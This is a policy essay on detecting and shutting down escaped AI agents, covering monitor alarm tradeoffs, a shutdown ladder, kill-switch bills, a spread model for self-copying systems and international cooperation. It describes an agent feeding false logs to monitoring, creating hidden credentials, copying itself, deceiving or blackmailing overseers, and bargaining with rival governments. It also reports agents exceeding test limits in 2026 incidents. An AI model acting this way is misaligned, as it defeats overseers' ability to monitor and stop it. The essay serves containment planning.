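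Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more escapes but also raises more false alarms, and this tradeoff is harder because escapes are rare. Suppose a developer runs a million agents a day and ten of them try to escape. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless agents. Staff then receive about 1,009 alarms a day, nine of them real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, checking them all would take 63 people eight hours. They would see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one, and might well start to assume that new alarms are false.

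Even so, acting on such weak evidence can be sensible. An action that would fully prevent the damage is worth taking if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the action's cost divided by the damage. If pausing an agent costs $1,000 and an escape would cause $1 million in damage, pausing is worthwhile when that chance is above 0.1 per cent, and here it is about 0.9 per cent. Cutting off a region's internet might cost $1 billion and prevent $10 billion in damage, which would require a chance above 10 per cent, so the same alarm would not justify it. Military retaliation needs far stronger evidence, since a mistaken attack on China could do more harm than the escaped AI.

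By this reasoning, the threshold for reporting an incident should be among the lowest, because reporting takes little effort and disrupts nobody. California has set a high threshold, and in most cases a developer doesn't have to report an incident until somebody has been hurt. With a lower threshold, the state would receive many reports of trivial malfunctions and would need staff who could sort them. But those reports would also show officials what ordinary failures look like, which they would need to know to recognise an unusual one.

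## Who has the power to switch off an escaped system?

Once an AI system's escape is detected, someone must have the physical means and legal authority to stop it. In the United States, that is nearly always a company. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what would happen if the companies failed and officials tried to cut the electricity instead. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Congress and California are considering new shutdown powers, but these would apply mainly to developers, who may not control the machines an escaped system runs on.

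### Six steps from monitoring to a power cut

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the cheapest and most precise at the bottom.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud company | The agent has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
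| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Companies that carry internet traffic, exchanges where networks meet, the data centre's operator | Officials must reach many private companies, may miss a connection, and have only ill-suited or untested legal powers |
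| 6. Cut the power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute abroad |

The higher steps generally harm more bystanders. Cancelling a password may affect only one agent, while shutting down a model affects all its users. Cutting the power to a building stops every computer in it, including those of unrelated customers.

In July 2026, the lower steps were enough to stop OpenAI's agents, but only after the first two steps had shown the weaknesses listed in the table.

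Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why people might have to cut an escaped system's power. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A hostile system would try to cause all four problems. It could deceive or blackmail the people in charge, falsify the monitoring data, or take over the computers that would carry out a shutdown order. The steps before cutting the power could therefore all fail together.

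### A rogue agent in a rented data centre

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately capable system running on hardware that people can identify. They avoid basing their argument on a threat to civilisation, because officials might then quickly disregard legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model from its developer and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space or computing capacity. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware.

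Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new passwords for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It then starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. The firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual because the agent supplies it with false logs.

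By this point, the first three steps have failed because the false logs have defeated the monitoring, nobody knows which passwords to cancel, and the developer cannot shut down a model on someone else's machines. The quickest remedy would be for the firm to switch off its rented machines as soon as a victim warned it. The remaining steps matter if the firm refuses, cannot be reached or trusts its logs more than the warning.

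The data centre's operator could also switch off the machines, perhaps within minutes. But it would have to act against a paying customer whose records look legitimate, and it might be sued if the warning proved wrong. If the operator declined, officials could try to cut the building off from the internet. They would have to find every company that connects it, and one missed connection would leave the agent online. The remaining option would be to cut off the building's electricity.

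### Why a power cut might not stop it

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The hardware is hard to find because running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run an escaped system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. Investigators may trace an attack to a rented account without learning which building the computers are in, and an agent with several accounts may be running in several buildings.

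Data centres also have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A drop in demand on the grid can therefore occur while the computers may still be running. Grid operators are already struggling with how suddenly these sites can disconnect. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) discusses the loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

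The US government sometimes relies on this backup power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Department of Energy told East Coast data centres to use their generators, which left more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). To stop an agent by cutting grid power, officials would have to disable the generators too, which would probably mean sending people to the site. But anyone who can get into the building and knows which machines the agent is using can switch off just those machines. Cutting the grid connection is therefore most useful when officials know which building the agent is in but not which machines it is using, and even then it works only if the backup power also fails.

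The law is another obstacle. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the US grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Their drafters did not expect an autonomous process inside a data center to endanger people thousands of miles away. A utility ordered to cut off a data center might reasonably ask a court whether it had to obey.

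A determined president might still find a way to cut off a customer's power. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how Donald Trump had the Department of Energy use powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring ageing coal plants. This shows that an administration can stretch old electricity laws a long way to keep power stations open. Using them to cut off a customer would be new, and someone would probably challenge it.

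### Why the courts are the likeliest route

If the companies do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues expect that the realistic way to force a shutdown would be a court order. They regard cutting grid power as "at best a weak backstop". A judge can order a particular company to switch off particular machines and punish it for disobeying. Such an order does not depend on electricity law and can be carried out without cutting off other customers in the building. It would also give a nervous data-centre operator legal cover to act against its own customer.

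The drawback of going to court is that it takes time, although in urgent cases a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the other side, sometimes within hours. Applicants must still know which company to name and have evidence that serious harm is imminent. In the rented data centre, the agent has falsified some of the best evidence. Heatmap News notes that the agent might copy itself elsewhere during the court process.

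Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis applies only to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. Some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and switching off one machine is unlikely to stop them. The analysis also considers only authority within the United States, not what other governments could do about a copy abroad. Its pessimism is telling because the chosen case favours the authorities. If officials cannot quickly stop a moderately capable agent in a known building, they will do worse against one that keeps moving.

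The US government has already taken AI models out of use by improvising with an existing law. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce placed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

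The June case shows that officials can have a model withdrawn without a special shutdown law, as long as the developer complies. It is much weaker evidence about whether officials could shut down an escaped model, because Anthropic controlled both models throughout and only had to cut off its customers' access to them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the House of Representatives want to replace such improvisation with a specific power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the bill was not written in response to the public reports.

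The U.S. Congress' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts those who offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

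A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. When writing them, it would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

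Companies would have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

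Without waiting for the company's report, the secretary of homeland security could determine that an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary.

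A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is about 15 per cent of daily revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year from its models, and nearly 15 times daily revenue for one that only just meets the $500 million threshold.

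The bill may not cover incidents like the one in July. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming once the agents had left it, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the break-in was still part of such testing. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to the problems the break-in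 caused. The sponsors could remove the doubt by changing the bill to count any unauthorised action against outside computers as an incident, wherever it started.

The bill would also do little about the agent in the rented data centre. The mid-sized firm probably earns far less from the agent than the $500 million needed to qualify, and the data centre's operator only provides the capacity. The developer might qualify, but it has no control over the agent. Homeland Security could try to solve this through its rules, for example by requiring developers to keep a way to shut down the models they license. Some developers might then stop licensing models to run on other companies' hardware.

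Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The objection is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires developers to keep a working means of shutdown. It is much stronger for the later steps on the ladder, where data-centre operators, network companies and utilities would have to act.

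In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which will give him more influence over the party's agenda in the next Congress.

A rival bill in the U.S. Congress, *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, includes a model "evading control" among the risks it addresses. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan proposed in November letting more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast found that no revised bill text had followed. Lieu opposes any federal standard that would prevent states from going further.

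### California's plan and the EU's market powers

California may act before Congress does. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main proposals. Developers would have to prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would cover training and development as well as deployment, so it could include unreleased models. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors.

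Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show they can shut them down, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

Making refusal the trigger limits the state's power, but it could cause delays while officials ask the company to act and decide whether its answer is a refusal. It also does not cover a company that is willing to shut down its model but can't because copies are running on other people's machines. California does have one practical advantage, which is that several of the largest developers have their headquarters there, and a manager in San Francisco can stop a model running on the company's computers in another state. California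 would find it harder to compel an independent data-centre operator outside the state.

None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will take over after that and has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. This is a power over products, similar in effect to the American export controls of June 2026. It is better suited to a developer selling a dangerous model than to an agent that has escaped from a test, because withdrawing a model from sale does not stop a copy already running elsewhere.

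### The case against an official kill switch

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the secretary of homeland security as the decision-maker, but it is much less precise about what could be shut off and when that would be justified.

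Pursuing an unintended goal, for example, could describe both an agent attacking a power grid and a shopping assistant that learned to recommend whatever earned the most commission. The bill gives more serious examples, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism, but does not limit the definition to them. A narrower definition would reduce this uncertainty but might force officials to wait until people had been hurt. The thresholds for declaring an emergency involve the same tradeoff. The bill already requires the secretary to find that an incident "has occurred", so strong evidence that one is about to occur would not be enough.

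The target of an order matters just as much, because shutting down "a model" might mean stopping one agent, one customer's copies or every product built on the same weights. If hospitals rely on the model, a complete shutdown could do more harm than the incident. The bill requires proportionate action, but this helps only if the company can separate the dangerous copies from the rest and customers have an alternative.

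Vague powers also invite abuse. An administration could threaten to shut down a company it disliked, or use the threat to win concessions on something unrelated. The coal-plant orders show how far officials can stretch a power intended for emergencies. Even if an order were simply a mistake, a company that earns $50 billion a year from its models would lose about $4 billion in revenue during a month-long shutdown. The company could go to court, but the bill does not specify whether judges could suspend the order while they considered the case.

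Supporters of the bill reply that the present arrangement is worse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu calls the use of export law against Anthropic's models awkward and wants a clear procedure instead. A clear procedure is also the best answer to the fear of abuse, because officials will probably intervene in a crisis whether or not they have a suitable law, and the bill would at least make them report to Congress and let the company appeal. But the bill leaves the older powers in place, so an administration could avoid its restrictions by continuing to use export controls.

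Supporters also make a commercial case. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes, which let it go fast. He expects customers to entrust more important work to developers who can stop their agents. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Popular support doesn't establish whether a shutdown order would reach the right machines in time.

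Lawmakers could separate the duty to keep a working kill switch from the government's power to order its use. Most objections concern the government's power. The duty would be useful even if no official ever issued an order, because the developer can usually act first, and OpenAI was slow to stop its tests in July even after an alarm. The same duty could apply to large data centres, which could agree in advance on whose warning they would accept and practise switching off a single customer's machines. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* likewise argues that the harder test of a government's emergency power is whether people know what evidence triggers it and have practised the shutdown procedure.

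## How many companies and countries would have to cooperate?

A shutdown order binds only the companies within a government's reach, but an AI system that can copy itself may run wherever it finds suitable hardware. Once it has spread beyond its developer's machines, stopping it depends on how many of its possible hosts would find a copy and switch it off. Epidemiologists face a similar problem in deciding what share of a population to vaccinate, and a simplified version of their calculation gives a rough idea of how many hosts would have to cooperate.

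### A simple model of spread

The figures in this model are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose each running copy of a system makes *g* new copies a day. A share *c* of the new copies land where institutions cooperate, and defenders there remove them after *T1* days. The rest land elsewhere and last *T2* days. An average copy then leaves *R* successors:

*R* = *g* × (*c* × *T1* + (1 − *c*) × *T2*)

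The part in brackets is the average lifetime of a copy. If *R* is above 1, each generation of copies is larger than the last, and if it is below 1, the spread eventually dies out.

Suppose each copy makes one new copy every five days (*g* = 0.2) and lasts two days where institutions cooperate and 60 days elsewhere.

| Share of copies landing where institutions cooperate | Average lifetime of a copy | Successors per copy (*R*) |
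|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 13.6 days | 2.72 |
| 90 per cent | 7.8 days | 1.56 |
| 95 per cent | 4.9 days | 0.98 |
| 99 per cent | 2.6 days | 0.52 |

At 90 per cent, the number of copies doubles about once a month. At 95 per cent, it falls slowly, taking nearly two years to halve.

Most of the spread comes from the few places that do not cooperate. When 90 per cent of copies land with cooperating institutions, the other 10 per cent make more than three-quarters of the new copies. The cooperating institutions therefore gain little by removing copies faster. Even if they removed every copy the moment it arrived, about 92 per cent of copies would have to land with them to contain the AI. If they instead helped the other places cut their removal time from 60 days to 30, a little over 89 per cent would be enough.

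Unlike a virus, which reaches its hosts by chance, a capable AI could look for hosts that won't remove it. If half the copies reached such hosts, *R* would be 6.2, and if nearly all did, it would approach 12. A coalition covering 95 per cent of the world's hardware could then fail badly, because *c* depends on where the copies go, not on how much hardware the coalition covers.

Cooperation also has to be fast. In the hypothetical system whose running copies double every day, each copy makes one new copy a day. If defenders took two days to remove a copy, *R* would be 2 even with every country taking part. The number of cooperating countries could determine whether the number of copies grew or shrank only if defenders removed the average copy in less than a day.

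The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out hardware limits. A country with a few thousand suitable chips cannot host millions of copies of a large AI model, and the cooperating countries could cut their connections to that country. The AI's spread might then level off, leaving a remnant that is hard to remove but cannot grow.

Fairly few institutions control the hardware needed to run the largest models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned most of it. If copies of the AI were distributed in proportion to these shares, full cooperation between the two countries would correspond to the 90 per cent row of the table, where the system still spreads. To contain it, they would also need Europe, the Gulf states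 and some others. A small model that runs on a laptop would have hundreds of millions of possible hosts, and no list of companies would cover them.

### What the Conficker worm showed

People have already tried to contain a program that copied itself across borders. Conficker, a worm (malicious software that spreads between computers without human help), appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows computers that lacked a security update Microsoft had released the month before. Estimates of its size in early 2009 ranged from several million computers to 15 million.

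Every day, each machine infected with the Conficker worm calculated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of these addresses to command all the machines that checked it. But defenders could calculate the same list and register or block the addresses first. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition to do this, later called the Conficker Working Group. It included security companies, university researchers and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system. It also included several registries, which manage all addresses with a given ending, such as .com. China's national registry was among them.

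The authors replied with a version that calculated 50,000 web addresses a day under about 110 domain endings, most of them national. Defenders found it in early March and saw from its code that it would start using the new list on 1 April. They had roughly four weeks to persuade registries around the world, most of which did not answer to ICANN, to block the addresses. They mostly succeeded. *Conficker Working Group: Lessons Learned*, a 2010 review by the Rendon Group for the US Department of Homeland Security, counts keeping the authors from taking control of the infected machines as the working group's biggest success. The authors still got around the block in April, using direct connections between infected machines to send some of them software for spam and fake virus warnings.

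According to the same review, the group's biggest shortcoming was its failure to clean up the infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group cut off the worm's addresses, long after its creators had abandoned it. Its comparison of countries found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Some internet providers may have decided that removing an abandoned worm was not worth the effort.

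To block the addresses, the defenders had to persuade only about a hundred organisations, and a registry could block its share with little effort. Cleaning the machines depended on millions of owners, many of whom did not know their machines were infected. The findings on national centres are also a reason for caution in estimating the share *c* in the model. A government can join every agreement and open a special office while the machines on its territory stay infected for years, so its signature is poor evidence that copies will be short-lived there.

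Some differences between an escaped AI and Conficker would help the AI, and others would help the defenders. Conficker needed instructions to be useful to its creators, so blocking a list of addresses disabled much of it. An AI agent with its own copy of the weights can choose its next step without contacting anyone, and defenders would not get four weeks' notice of its plans, as they did with Conficker. But a large model can't run on an old home computer. It needs expensive chips, whose owners bill for their use and notice when they are busy, so they should find it faster than home users find a worm.

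ICANN learned from the episode that registries needed permission in advance, so it later created a fast procedure for them to get a waiver from their contracts during a security emergency. A cloud company that had to break its contract with a customer to remove an AI would need a similar procedure.

### What unites rival governments, and what divides them

No government gains from an AI that nobody controls. Such a system could attack any country's hospitals, banks or weapons, and a copy that survives in one country threatens all the others. Even hostile governments therefore have a reason to help each other. This is why all four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wished for a back channel to Beijing once they knew that AI agents were behind the attack.

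In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the same two commitments on AI in *Urgent* (2026). Chinese and American officials rarely describe a summit in such similar terms, so both sides probably wanted the channel.

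Using it would still take trust. A government that warns a rival about an escaped AI admits that one of its own laboratories has failed, and may reveal what the system can do. The rival may doubt the warning, because blaming an escaped AI would be a convenient excuse for an ordinary cyberattack. OpenAI's internal records settled the matter in the Hugging Face case, but a government would hesitate to give a competitor such records, because they would show how its own most advanced models work.

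Each side also wants to stay ahead. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Donald Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers with Xi, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes a similar split when the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the same week, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the relationship. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also saw a shared risk alongside continuing competition. A country has the least reason to slow down when it believes it is far ahead, and a country that is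 behind may suspect that talk of safety is a way to keep it there.

Neither tension rules out cooperation against an AI that has already escaped. The leader would lose some of its lead by slowing down, but very little by removing a runaway AI from its own data centres. Governments could therefore agree on removal even if they still disagree about the pace of development.

Open-weight models complicate even this limited agreement. If the escaped system's weights are public, anyone can start a new copy after the old ones are gone. In the model, if *R* is 0.98 and one person starts a new copy each day, the number of running copies would settle at about 245 instead of falling to zero. Governments would need to keep removing copies for as long as people kept starting them.

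American companies do not agree about open weights either. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign a joint letter supporting open-weight models and published its own position instead (Willison, 2026). Amodei warned that models could be misused in cyberattacks and biological attacks, and called for action against companies that copy rivals' models on an industrial scale. He added that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights.

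### An AI that offers one side help

The argument so far assumes that governments see an escaped AI as a common enemy, but the AI might give one of them a reason not to. For example, if copies of a capable system were running in two rival countries, the copy in one could offer to find weaknesses in the other country's military networks if officials left it running.

Sensible officials could accept the offer if they believed that they could switch the system off later and that the other country had received the same offer. Accepting would seem better whatever the other country did, because it would give them an advantage if the other country refused and keep them from being defenceless if it accepted. Both countries therefore accept, and the system gains protectors on both sides of the border. Both would have been better off if they had refused together. In the model, the system has turned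 two cooperative places into uncooperative ones, which raises *R*.

The weak point in this reasoning is the belief that officials could switch the system off later. If they saw even a modest chance that they could not, the advantage might look small beside the risk. But governments have often armed groups they could not control, because those groups were fighting a rival. An AI could also make its offer gradually, starting with something harmless such as medical research, so that officials never face one clear decision.

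Two governments would be better defended against an escaped AI if they talked to each other. If it made both the same promise, they would have evidence of its dishonesty, but only if they compared its offers. They could agree in advance to report any approach from an escaped AI, much as some employers require staff to report bribes. Neither could be sure that the other was keeping the agreement, but each would know that the AI might reveal a secret deal whenever that suited it, which would make such a deal more dangerous.

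Nobody has documented such an offer. The agents in the July break-in recruited one another, but they were pursuing a test score and did not bargain with governments. The scenario would require abilities and lasting aims that those agents did not show. It matters for planning because it would weaken cooperation just when the AI was most capable.

### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes a strategy that relies less on goodwill. It considers a country whose rival is racing to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may dominate everyone else, or it may lose control and put everyone in danger. Either way, the first country has reason to stop the project, which it can do through sabotage ranging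 from covert cyberattacks on the training to missile strikes on the data centres.

The rival knows this, so it holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading powers are already in it. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which acts of sabotage would come first, building data centres away from cities, and giving one another more insight into large projects. The other two parts of their strategy are keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other reckless actors, and competing through means such as domestic chip production.

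The standoff requires each side to see what the other is building. Missile silos and nuclear tests can be detected, whereas a breakthrough in training could look like ordinary work in a data centre. Each side must also recognise when a project has become dangerous, in time to sabotage it. Acting too early would mean attacking a rival's industry for no reason. A country might also respond to the threat of sabotage by hiding its projects and scattering them over many sites, which would make an AI's escape harder for outsiders to notice.

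Threats of sabotage might restrain the builders of a dangerous system, but they would do little to stop one that had already escaped. A strike on the data centre where it began would not reach copies elsewhere. Foreign hackers or missiles could remove copies from a country that refused to do so itself, which would shorten *T2* without its consent. But that country would come under attack during a crisis in which nobody was sure who had attacked whom. The parts of the strategy that would help most with containment are tracking advanced chips, so that governments know where to look for copies, and protecting weights better, so that there are fewer copies to find.

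### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Before an escape, no government knows whether it will lose control of an AI or be harmed by another country's, so each has some reason to accept terms that would be fair in either position. Afterwards, the country of origin will want secrecy and its neighbours will want compensation, which would probably make agreement harder. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about slowing AI development in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warning that without groundwork it will be too late to coordinate except through "much worse mechanisms".

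Chatham House likewise argues for drafting international agreements in advance. Such an agreement could spare officials from having to improvise in an emergency. It could specify which events require a warning, which office receives it, and which records the sender must supply. It could also commit each country to have its cloud companies suspend an identified account within hours, and describe how to tell whether an operation is meant to remove an AI or is an attack.

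China has gone furthest in fitting AI into its ordinary emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* explains that Chinese authorities are extending the country's four-phase emergency system (prevention, warning, response and recovery) to advanced AI. The prevention and warning phases still lack concrete procedures, and the paper proposes filling them with methods that Western developers already use, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding in advance which safeguards each result would trigger. If China and the United States used similar tests and thresholds, Chinese officials would understand an American warning more quickly. But China's plans cover only its own territory and do not oblige it to help anyone else.

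The American and Chinese plans for a shared channel still lack detail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the November talks, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would keep competing but would share testing methods and set up a direct line for serious incidents. Two days before the leaders met, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That may make an AI less likely to start a war by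 mistake, but it does not help anyone find an escaped system.

A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to talk regularly before the first emergency. Regular calls about minor malfunctions would give officials on both sides practice and make a warning about a serious one look less like an accusation.

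On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must also serve the public good and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries.

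The G20 is a sensible place to start because its members, which include the United States, China and the European Union, have most of the world's AI hardware. The first three guardrails would help people detect an escape and report it. But none of the four commits a country to remove a system that came from someone else's laboratory, which matters most in the model of spread. If governments agree only on principles, the result might be the kind of cooperation that left the Conficker worm on a million machines. Trump's opposition to global rules is also an obstacle, because a compact without the United States would leave out most of the hardware it is meant to cover. Britain could reduce that obstacle by seeking a narrow promise to give warnings and remove escaped systems before it seeks any rules on development.

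### How companies responded to one another in 2026

The companies that build advanced AI face a problem much like that of the two governments with the tempting offer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two parties would both be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

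On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in, many employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They also wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

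Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on the statement the day after it appeared, and Willison counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several senior people at Google. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also signed, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

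Three weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller experiments continued. OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its model Astra had dangerous hacking abilities. Neither reason depended on what its rivals did.

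Anthropic at first appeared not to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. On 27 August, Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic for not responding to OpenAI, especially as the company had called for a temporary pause on AI development in June. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It did so after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

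Anthropic's pause therefore looks more like a reaction to its own failures than an answer to OpenAI's. The order of events also shows why informal cooperation is difficult. In a repeated dilemma, each party can reward the other's restraint with its own, but only if it can see that restraint. For weeks, outsiders criticised Anthropic for not pausing when it already had. A rival that wanted to match the pause could not have known about it, and nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was real.

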